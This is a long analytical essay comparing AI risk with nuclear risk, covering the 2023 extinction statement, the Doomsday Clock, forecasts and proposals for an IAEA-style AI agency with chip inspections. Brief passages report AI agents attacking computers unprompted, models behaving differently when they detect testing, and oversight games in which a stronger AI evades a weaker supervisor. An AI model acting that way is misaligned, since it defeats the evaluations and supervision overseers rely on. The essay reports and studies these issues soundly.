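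A strong objection to calling Altman or Amodei an Oppenheimer is that their companies sell the product and compete for customers, which gives them a reason to keep going that he lacked. Altman declined shares when OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, but the company still needed investors. Executives can also delay a release or decline a customer without asking a president. Oppenheimer didn't have that power, so if anything they are more responsible than he was.

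Torenberg, who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses the same difference to argue for government control. He wrote in March 2026, during a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over the conditions the company wanted to set on military access to its models. He imagines Oppenheimer in 1945 running a private company, "McBombalds", that makes fast food and atomic bombs. The company offers Truman a public demonstration over an uninhabited area, or a bomb that disarms itself near cities, but keeps unrestricted bombs for itself. Few readers would want Oppenheimer's company to have that power. Torenberg concludes that anyone who objects to the government having AI weapons must say who else deserves them.

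His question is fair if AI is comparable to an atomic bomb, but he takes that premise from Anthropic's warnings and doesn't defend it. Companies mostly buy AI models for ordinary work, and a supplier that restricts some uses of a general product does not control an arsenal. The story also gets Oppenheimer's position wrong. He advised against the demonstration, which Szilard and Franck's group wanted.

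More seriously, the phrase turns a political choice into a drama about one person's conscience. Truman thought the decision to use the bomb was his and had no patience with Oppenheimer's guilt. The committee Oppenheimer chaired in 1949 agreed to oppose a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled it. If a panel of the country's leading nuclear scientists could not stop a weapon, the feelings of an AI company's chief executive are unlikely to settle what happens with AI. Laws, contracts and treaties will matter more, and the public has a claim to be heard on all of them.

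A defender of the phrase can reply that laws come slowly and that, in the meantime, the phrase directs attention to people who can still refuse. Few Manhattan Project scientists had much chance to refuse, and secrecy rules kept them from discussing the bomb in public. AI researchers know what they are building and can resign, publish their reasons and find other well-paid work within weeks. Companies also depend on them. Karp himself complains that Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested. The Pentagon continued the work, known as Project Maven, and Palantir became one of its main contractors.

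## Extinction risk set beside nuclear war, and the Doomsday Clock

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of AI researchers have signed it, though few have resigned over the dangers of their work. The signatories listed in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates, who had found the nuclear record reassuring in 2019, also signed, as did several professors in China and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta signed the statement.

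Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The new statement asked for no particular policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that its preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a short text would open up the discussion and let worried experts see how many others agreed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message.

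The statement was short enough that a chief executive who opposed a pause could sign it alongside a professor who wanted one. It gave no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone. The signatures are good evidence that well-informed people were worried, but poor evidence of how large the risk is. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the suspicion that the statement was a marketing ploy, and other critics thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. A company does advertise its product's power by calling it a threat to humanity, but Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and many of the academics who signed had nothing to sell.

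### What "alongside" claims

Because "alongside" follows "a global priority", the grammar supports reading it only as a claim about priority, though readers can also take it as a claim about probability or severity. The signatories did not rank the three risks, even by priority.

Two risks can deserve equal priority without being equally likely. Suppose a nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of happening and would kill a tenth of humanity, while AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths in both cases are 1 percent of humanity. A government might still spend more on whichever risk it knew how to reduce.

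Taken literally, the sentence compares the worst possible outcome of AI, extinction, with two kinds of event, pandemics and nuclear wars. These would usually be less severe, because many people would probably survive them.

A stronger reading of the statement spread immediately. The headline of the center's own press release put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the statement people had signed did not compare the sizes of the risks. On June 12 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told reporters that experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war".

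Other leaders quoted the sentence accurately. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, did the same in a speech in October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but mentioned neither extinction nor nuclear war.

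The best-known successor to the 2023 statement dropped the comparison with nuclear war and made no other. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), published on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The accompanying paragraph mentions "potential human extinction", along with economic obsolescence and lost freedoms. Hinton signed again, along with Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and presented the new text as building on earlier letters, including the Center's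 own.

The 2025 signatories wanted a specific policy, and mentioning nuclear war would have added little to it. They demanded agreement on safety before anyone builds the machine, which is more like licensing nuclear power stations than controlling bombs, although they did not mention reactors either.

### How the Bulletin sets its clock

In the 2023 press release, Hendrycks claimed that the world "has successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and asked for the same effort on AI. Four months earlier, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had announced that humanity was closer to catastrophe than ever. Albert Einstein, Oppenheimer and Manhattan Project scientists from Chicago founded the Bulletin in 1945, and two years later its magazine cover introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight means global catastrophe.

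Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew the clock, set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye", according to Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then moved the hands as he saw fit after talking to advisers. Since his death in 1973, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a group of nuclear, climate and technology experts, has decided where to set them. It consults a second board, which includes eight Nobel laureates.

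Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in *The Doomsday Clock*, published by The Walrus, that the board sets the time by judging whether humanity is safer or in greater danger than in previous years, not by feeding data into a computer. The board tends to move the hands back after arms control agreements, and it made its largest such move in 1991, at the end of the Cold War. It formally added climate change to the threats it considers in 2007, and later added technologies including AI.

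| Announcement | Seconds to midnight | AI in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 90 | Not named |
| January 2024 | 90 | Existential risk from AI is "highly contested" |
| January 2025 | 89 | An existential threat from AI on its own is "highly speculative", but the dangers will grow |
| January 2026 | 85 | Pathogen design, disinformation and military use, including nuclear command |

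The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) came out eight weeks after the launch of ChatGPT and attributed the new time largely to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the Bulletin's board called generative AI the most significant development in disruptive technologies. It noted that some respected experts feared existential risks and that others thought such fears distracted from immediate harm. In *Closer than ever* (2025), the board leaned toward the doubters.

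By January 2026 the board had stopped discussing whether AI might be an existential threat by itself. The main text of the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) still lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among "apocalyptic dangers", but the board's specific concerns are about what people might do with AI. The board has therefore never adopted the comparison of May 2023, and treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Its latest statement predates the incidents of summer 2026 and the warnings from laboratory staff that followed, so the next one, due in January 2027, will better show whether its view has changed.

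### AI as a danger and AI as a trigger

The Bulletin argues that AI can physically harm people only through a device that acts on the world or through human decisions. In 2024 its board imagined someone connecting the nuclear launch button to ChatGPT. This would put humanity's existence at risk, the board said, "but the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI".

This example is less decisive than it looks. Warheads do no damage until someone or something launches them, so the AI and the weapons would both cause the disaster. The example also assumes that a person connects the AI to the weapons, but nobody connected OpenAI's agents to the computers they attacked in July 2026.

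The distinction is still useful because the two dangers call for different policies. Someone who worries that AI makes nuclear war more likely can ask nuclear powers to keep AI out of launch decisions, without seeking limits on the rest of the industry. The Bulletin proposed something similar in 2026, when it asked the United States, Russia and China to negotiate guidelines on military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control. Such guidelines would not stop an AI from designing a pathogen or taking over computer networks, so someone who fears those things has to seek limits on the AI itself.

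According to the board, Russia has announced plans to include AI in its nuclear command systems. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has promised that a human will always make the final decision but expects that AI may help inform it. Herb Lin, a board member, asked in Dombovari's *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025) whether, how and when AI should support such decisions. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If the warning comes from a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect, the president still decides what to order but has to rely on the model for the facts. In the Bulletin's 2026 section on disruptive technologies, the board calls heavy dependence on such "black-box systems" a serious danger even with a human in charge.

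A nuclear war that AI helped to start would be a catastrophe, but it probably wouldn't end humanity. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined this scenario in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They thought that even a war that used every existing warhead would be unlikely to kill everyone, because people are so numerous and live in so many places. The risk that AI could trigger a nuclear war is therefore mostly a risk of hundreds of millions or billions of deaths, while the 2023 statement was about extinction.

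### Is the clock a measure?

The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout 1962, even during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Bulletin moved it back to twelve in 1963 after a treaty limited nuclear tests. Paste's *The Doomsday Clock Is Stupid* mocks the Bulletin for missing such a dangerous moment. The Bulletin replies that the crisis was over within weeks and that its lessons soon led to safer arrangements, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow. That answer is reasonable if the clock tracks long-term trends, but then the clock can't also show how near war is on a given day.

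The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that a clock suggests a countdown, although nuclear war has no scheduled time. Bronson answered that he should learn about the "painstaking and serious process" by which the board sets the clock. In 2022 a team of Stanford undergraduates tried to do that, each spending several hours in the Bulletin's archives. *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022), an essay published by the Bulletin itself, describes what they found. They could see that the board had thought carefully, but not how it had turned events into seconds. Sarah Yribarren, the team's captain, suspected that the board worked out the general mood and then "put a number for the vibe". She asked for a published key showing what each event was worth.

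The 2026 statement comes with no such key, so outsiders can't tell whether AI accounts for any of the four seconds the hands moved.

Other critics think the clock reflects the board's politics. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains in *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) of an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events". The Spectator reports that the physicist Lawrence Krauss, a former member of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, wants to retire the clock. He argues that its founders meant it to measure only nuclear danger. His objection applies to AI as well as to climate change, because a single clock can't show that one danger has fallen while another has risen.

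The Bulletin's best defense is that it never promised the clock would measure risk. In 2025, Daniel Holz, who chairs its Science and Security Board, said the clock's purpose was to start "a global conversation" about existential threats. That is a legitimate aim, and the annual announcement does get attention. But a speaker who cites the clock as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous is claiming more for it than Holz does.

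### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the 2023 press release, Hendrycks urged AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb. One of those conversations was about whether a bomb could destroy the world. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists in Berkeley to work out how a bomb might function. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Each fusion would release energy, which could heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hydrogen in the oceans might burn in the same way.

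Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan, where Arthur Compton, the director of the bomb research at Chicago, was on holiday. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He decided that nobody should build the bomb unless they had firmly concluded that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Another physicist in the group, Hans Bethe, soon found that Teller had made unjustified assumptions, and the work went on.

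Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. In outline it runs:

1. A fire can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the heated air loses it.
2. To be safe, assume that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than anyone has reason to expect.
3. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei, and much of that radiation escapes from the burning region.
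4. Compare the gain with the loss at every temperature.

The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at its narrowest, at around 100 billion degrees, the loss was about 1.6 times the gain. No bomb then under consideration could reach that temperature. The three physicists still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and experiments had tested little of it.

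The limit of three in a million comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the probability of destroying the earth had been higher than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. This account is doubtful because Buck paraphrased him, his memoir has no such number, and the 1946 calculation produced a ratio of energies, not a probability. When a writer repeated the story in the Bulletin in 1975, 13 years after Compton's death, Bethe replied that ignition had been impossible and that no such odds had ever existed.

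The limit provides a standard for comparison even if Compton never set it. The expected number of deaths is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

| Risk of extinction | Population | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a million, in 1945 | 2.3 billion | about 7,000 |
| Three in a million, in 2026 | 8.3 billion | about 25,000 |
| 1 percent, in 2026 | 8.3 billion | 83 million |

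A 1 percent risk of extinction from AI would be more than 3,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. The expected number of deaths would be about the same as in the Second World War, without counting people who would have been born later. Many of the people who build AI put the risk higher than 1 percent.

### Why nobody can calculate the AI risk in the same way

The physicists of the 1940s had a narrow question, whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and well-tested laws for answering it. They did not need to know exactly how readily nitrogen fuses, because they could assume the worst and still show that the reaction would die out. Nobody can do the same for AI, because no known law connects the computing power used in training to the goals of the resulting system, and assuming the worst about a superintelligence doesn't lead to a reassuring answer. The outcome also depends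 on what companies, governments and users decide to do. A figure of 1 percent for AI is therefore somebody's judgment, though it may be a careful one.

Calculations could not remove all doubt either, because they can be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the number it produces. Suppose a proof of safety has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error, and one in a hundred such errors would lead to disaster. The risk is then at least ten in a million, already above Compton's supposed limit. In 1954 American weapon designers expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium in the bomb would react.

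Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to attempt the calculation anyway. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three of his students proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to AGI ends with people losing control, and put it above 90 percent. They studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, using four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to catch it. When the stronger side was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, supervision succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debate game but only 9 to 14 percent in the other three.

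That last step rests on large assumptions, including that the games resemble real supervision and that developers would have no other safeguards. The physicists of 1946 chose assumptions unfavorable to their own project and still found it safe. Tegmark's figure could be far too high even if his arithmetic is correct. His proposal still has merit, because a company that published its number would also have to publish its assumptions, and outsiders could challenge them as Bethe challenged Teller's.

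### Forecasts of both risks

Without a calculation, the alternative is to ask people with relevant knowledge or a good record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute did both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on earlier short-term questions, and 80 experts. They estimated the probability that each danger would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, or extinction, meaning that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. These were the median answers for the period to 2100:

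| Event | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the greater risk for catastrophe, but the other group disagreed. Whether AI belongs "alongside" nuclear war therefore depends on whether people fear mass death or extinction. The groups debated for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but their views on AI barely converged.

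Participants also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2025 review of the forecasts that had come due, the institute noted that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies announced in July 2025 that their models had done so. This is a reason to doubt the low extinction estimates, though the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on such questions and their views of long-term risk.

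Two later surveys produced similar median estimates for outcomes of different severity. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as more than 10 million deaths, and their median answer was also about 5 percent. A war could kill that many people and still leave more than 99 percent of humanity alive.

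## Proposals for an IAEA for AI

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Both have also called for an international body to oversee AI, with the IAEA as a model. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* points out that leaders who call for a global AI agency have different organizations in mind. Altman wants something like the IAEA, for instance, while Rishi Sunak wanted a joint research center like CERN.

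### What the IAEA does

The IAEA's civilian work includes helping countries set up radiotherapy for cancer patients, breed hardier crops and trace groundwater. States that give up nuclear weapons under the NPT expect this help in return.

Lawyers call the agency's checks on nuclear material "safeguards". Each NPT member without nuclear weapons signs an agreement that covers all its nuclear material, and the agency then works much like an auditor:

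1. The state declares how much material it has and where.
2. Plant operators record everything that comes in and goes out.
3. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
4. The agency adds receipts to the opening stock, subtracts shipments and the closing stock, and asks about any difference.

A difference becomes serious when it approaches a "significant quantity", the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and the agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. Bookkeeping alone can't always detect such a loss in time. A large plant may separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

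The original agreements gave inspectors routine access only to places the state had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, nuclear research and any factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to see other places at 24 hours' notice, and they can wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles may reveal secret enrichment. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force.

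The IAEA can't punish a state that breaks its agreement. Its 35-member Board of Governors reports the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Those five countries (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are also the NPT's recognized nuclear powers, and the treaty doesn't require them to accept inspections, though they have volunteered some civilian sites. The most capable AI models come from the United States and China, so an AI agency with the same rules would not be able to require inspections in the countries that worry people most.

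### Iraq and North Korea

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls the IAEA "extraordinarily successful" at safeguarding, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. It also credits the agency with helping to reverse violations everywhere except North Korea.

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center, in the 1980s and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings at the same center. The agency learned how large the program was only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They found that Iraq had built electromagnetic separators, which Oak Ridge had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and which most experts considered obsolete. The Additional Protocol covers undeclared sites because the earlier inspections had missed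 this work.

In North Korea the inspectors did catch the violation. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's chemical analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze the program in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb in 2006.

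An AI agency could miss an undeclared data center, or it could find a violation that no government was willing to act on. The second problem would be worse for AI, since the United States and China could each veto any measure against themselves.

In 2023, Chatham House counted Iran among the agency's successes "thus far". The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, judges that Israeli and US efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its program have not succeeded so far. It also notes that the NPT's members failed to agree on an outcome document at their 2026 review conference.

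Advocates of the model can still point to a good long-term result. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspections helped, but so did American promises to defend allies and the cost and difficulty of making a bomb.

### What each speaker asked for

The most detailed early proposal was OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, written by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in May 2023. It called for an international authority over every AI project above some threshold of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how they deployed their models, and set rules for securing them. Tracking chips and electricity use would help it find these projects. Companies could follow the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries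 could then make them law.

In the same post, Altman and his co-founders argued against trying to stop superintelligence, because this would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail anyway. Their own proposal also needs a good deal of surveillance, since an authority can't inspect a project it hasn't found. They could answer that a developer who is allowed to continue under inspection has less reason to hide than one who faces a ban.

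In his Senate testimony the week before, Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent but spoke mainly about the United States. Quartz reported that he asked for a new federal agency to license large models, along with safety standards and audits.

Guterres supported the idea of an IAEA for AI on June 12, 2023. He liked the IAEA because it combined expertise with some regulatory powers, but said only the UN's member states could create such a body for AI. In 2025, Hassabis proposed three institutions. The first, like CERN, would do joint research on making AGI safe. The second, like the IAEA, would monitor unsafe projects. The third, a sort of technical UN, would let many countries decide how to use the results.

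Altman returned to the subject at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said the world might need something like the IAEA for international coordination and stressed that it must respond quickly as circumstances change. He did not mention inspecting laboratories.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat who had run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, published the essay *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* in September 2026. It cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world had governed before. In a November interview, however, Robinson said that AI has "no precise model" to follow, according to Infobae's *Mary Robinson reclama una gobernanza internacional de la IA* (2026, in Spanish). She wants safety tests for AI systems and, eventually, governance linked to the UN, and she called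 it shameful that washing machines are more heavily regulated than AI. She had earlier asked for binding global rules in a statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders that she then chaired.

| Speaker | What the body would do | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, May 2023 | Inspect, audit, set standards, restrict deployment | Every project above a threshold |
| Altman to the Senate, May 2023 | License, set standards, audit | Companies, through a US agency |
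| Guterres, June 2023 | Supply expertise, with some regulation | Member states that agree to create it |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Monitor unsafe projects, alongside joint research | Developers of AGI |
| Altman in New Delhi, February 2026 | Coordinate and respond quickly | Left open |
| Robinson, 2024 to 2026 | Test systems and set binding rules, with UN-linked oversight | Companies and governments |

Of these, only OpenAI's 2023 proposal describes in any detail a body like the IAEA's inspection arm. Altman's own version had become much milder by 2026.

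The companies' versions mostly omit the benefits that the IAEA offers in return for inspection. These are more prominent in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore. It calls for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, partly on grounds of fairness, since without deliberate governance AI may widen existing gaps in computing power, data and talent. The benefits matter politically because a country with no frontier laboratory has little reason to join an agency that offers it only rules.

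### Chips in place of uranium

Advocates usually want an AI agency's inspectors to count advanced chips, as IAEA inspectors count enriched uranium. The unstated premise is that whoever controls a scarce input also controls the dangerous product made with it.

Several facts support the comparison. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Large data centers use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. A big training run takes months, so an inspector visiting monthly, as the IAEA's deadline for plutonium implies, could catch it before it finished.

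Chips are closer to centrifuges than to uranium, however. A centrifuge produces the material that goes into a bomb, while a chip produces a model and can then start on another one. Counting chips therefore shows how much training a country could do, but not what it has trained. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a remedy in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
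2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the record, and repeat small parts of the calculation to check that the record is true.

Inspecting AI chips would give AI something like the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material. This works only if inspectors know where the chips are, so somebody would have to register each one as it left the factory. Nobody has yet tried the scheme under an international agreement.

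A harder problem is that the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model falls as training methods improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models falls about threefold each year, though with wide uncertainty. The significant quantity of plutonium, by contrast, has stayed at 8 kilograms since the 1970s. Critics think that figure is too high, because the Nagasaki bomb needed only about 6 kilograms, but the physics of a chain reaction does not change.

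Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, is dangerous enough to need inspection. After *t* years, developers could train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP. The last column below shows how many of Nvidia's H100 chips that would take if they ran for 100 days at 40 percent of capacity.

| Years later | FLOP for the same capability | H100 chips needed |
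|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | about 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about 3,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 360 |

At the start, the project needs one of the world's larger data centers. Four years later it needs about 45 eight-chip servers, which would fit in an ordinary computer room. Newer chips would reduce the number further. An agency that left its threshold at 10²⁶ would miss a growing number of dangerous models, but one that lowered the threshold to keep up would soon have thousands of sites to visit.

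Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, mentions a dispute in Washington over whether Chinese companies had copied American models' abilities this way. If abilities can be copied like this, the amount of computation used to train the new model is an even poorer guide to what it can do.

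The best reply is that an agency doesn't have to control a capability forever. New dangers should appear first in the largest projects, which only a few companies can afford. If inspectors find that a new model can break into power grids, for example, grid owners have perhaps two or three years to prepare before much smaller groups can build its equal. The agency would mainly provide early warning. This role is useful but more modest than the IAEA's, and it helps only against dangers for which somebody can prepare a defense.

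### Weights that anyone can copy

The inspectors' work gets harder once a model exists. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory as it would be if someone stole plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters may take up no more than a terabyte or two, which fits on a portable drive.

Proponents can answer that secrets leaked in the nuclear case too. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought designs and thousands of parts but never enriched any significant amount of uranium, because running a centrifuge plant is difficult. This reply is only partly convincing, because a stolen model, unlike a stolen design, needs only chips to run. But running thousands of copies at once takes many chips, so inspectors who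 knew where the large clusters were could limit the scale of misuse, though not prevent it.

Some developers publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, so nobody has to steal them. An agency would have to judge such a model before release, because published weights can't be recalled. Blocking a release would conflict with the agency's promise to share benefits, since free models are now among the main ways for poorer countries to use advanced AI on their own terms. The IAEA can help a country get a reactor and then inspect it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to offer access over the internet without releasing the weights, which would leave those countries dependent on whoever held them.

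### Private developers

The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which require private power companies to let inspectors in. The objection that private companies build AI is therefore weaker than it sounds. Üzümcü's former organization, the OPCW, is an even better precedent. It routinely inspects commercial chemical plants, and its treaty applies to the United States and China on the same terms as to every other member. Its weak point is that no member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of another member it suspects of cheating.

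Companies would still worry about trade secrets, as chemical manufacturers did. The speed of AI development is a greater difficulty. Bayer (2025) considers the IAEA comparison only partly valid because AI development is decentralized and fast. The IAEA began full inspections under the NPT 15 years after it was founded and got the Additional Protocol after 40. An AI agency that also took 15 years would be writing its first serious rules around 2040.

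Inspectors would also have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, whereas they can weigh plutonium. If a model doesn't do something harmful in a test, it may be incapable of it, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Chatham House argues that the motivation for nuclear inspections was clearer, because nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable" risk from early on, and after Hiroshima it was clear what inspections were meant to prevent.

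### What the UN has built

Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and it published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The members considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce but did not recommend one for the time being. They thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They proposed lighter institutions first, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, an exchange on technical standards, a fund to help poorer countries, and a small AI office inside the UN.

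The UN has since set up the first two. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) reports that a panel of 40 researchers released its first assessment on July 1, 2026, a week before the first global dialogue in Geneva. Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, uses civil aviation as a model. In 1944 governments replaced differing national rules with common ones under a single organization, and accident rates later fell dramatically. The panel resembles the UN's climate science panel more than the IAEA, since its members assess research and do not carry out inspections.

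This fits a forecast in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which predicted a "regime complex" of several overlapping institutions with different tasks, rather than a single AI agency. Such an arrangement is easier to start because each institution needs consent only from the countries that join it. But it also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else is responsible for the most dangerous models.

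### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On September 21, 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway came closer to an official proposal with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatures, from the president of the European Commission and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

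The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They don't define the thresholds or say what the states would do after meeting.

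The text never mentions the IAEA, but Støre made the comparison himself, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported. Stubb said he preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea only because the UN was involved. The Romanian site DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* relays Stubb's remarks from Politico and interprets them as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre thought the smaller G7 and G20 might be better places to start.

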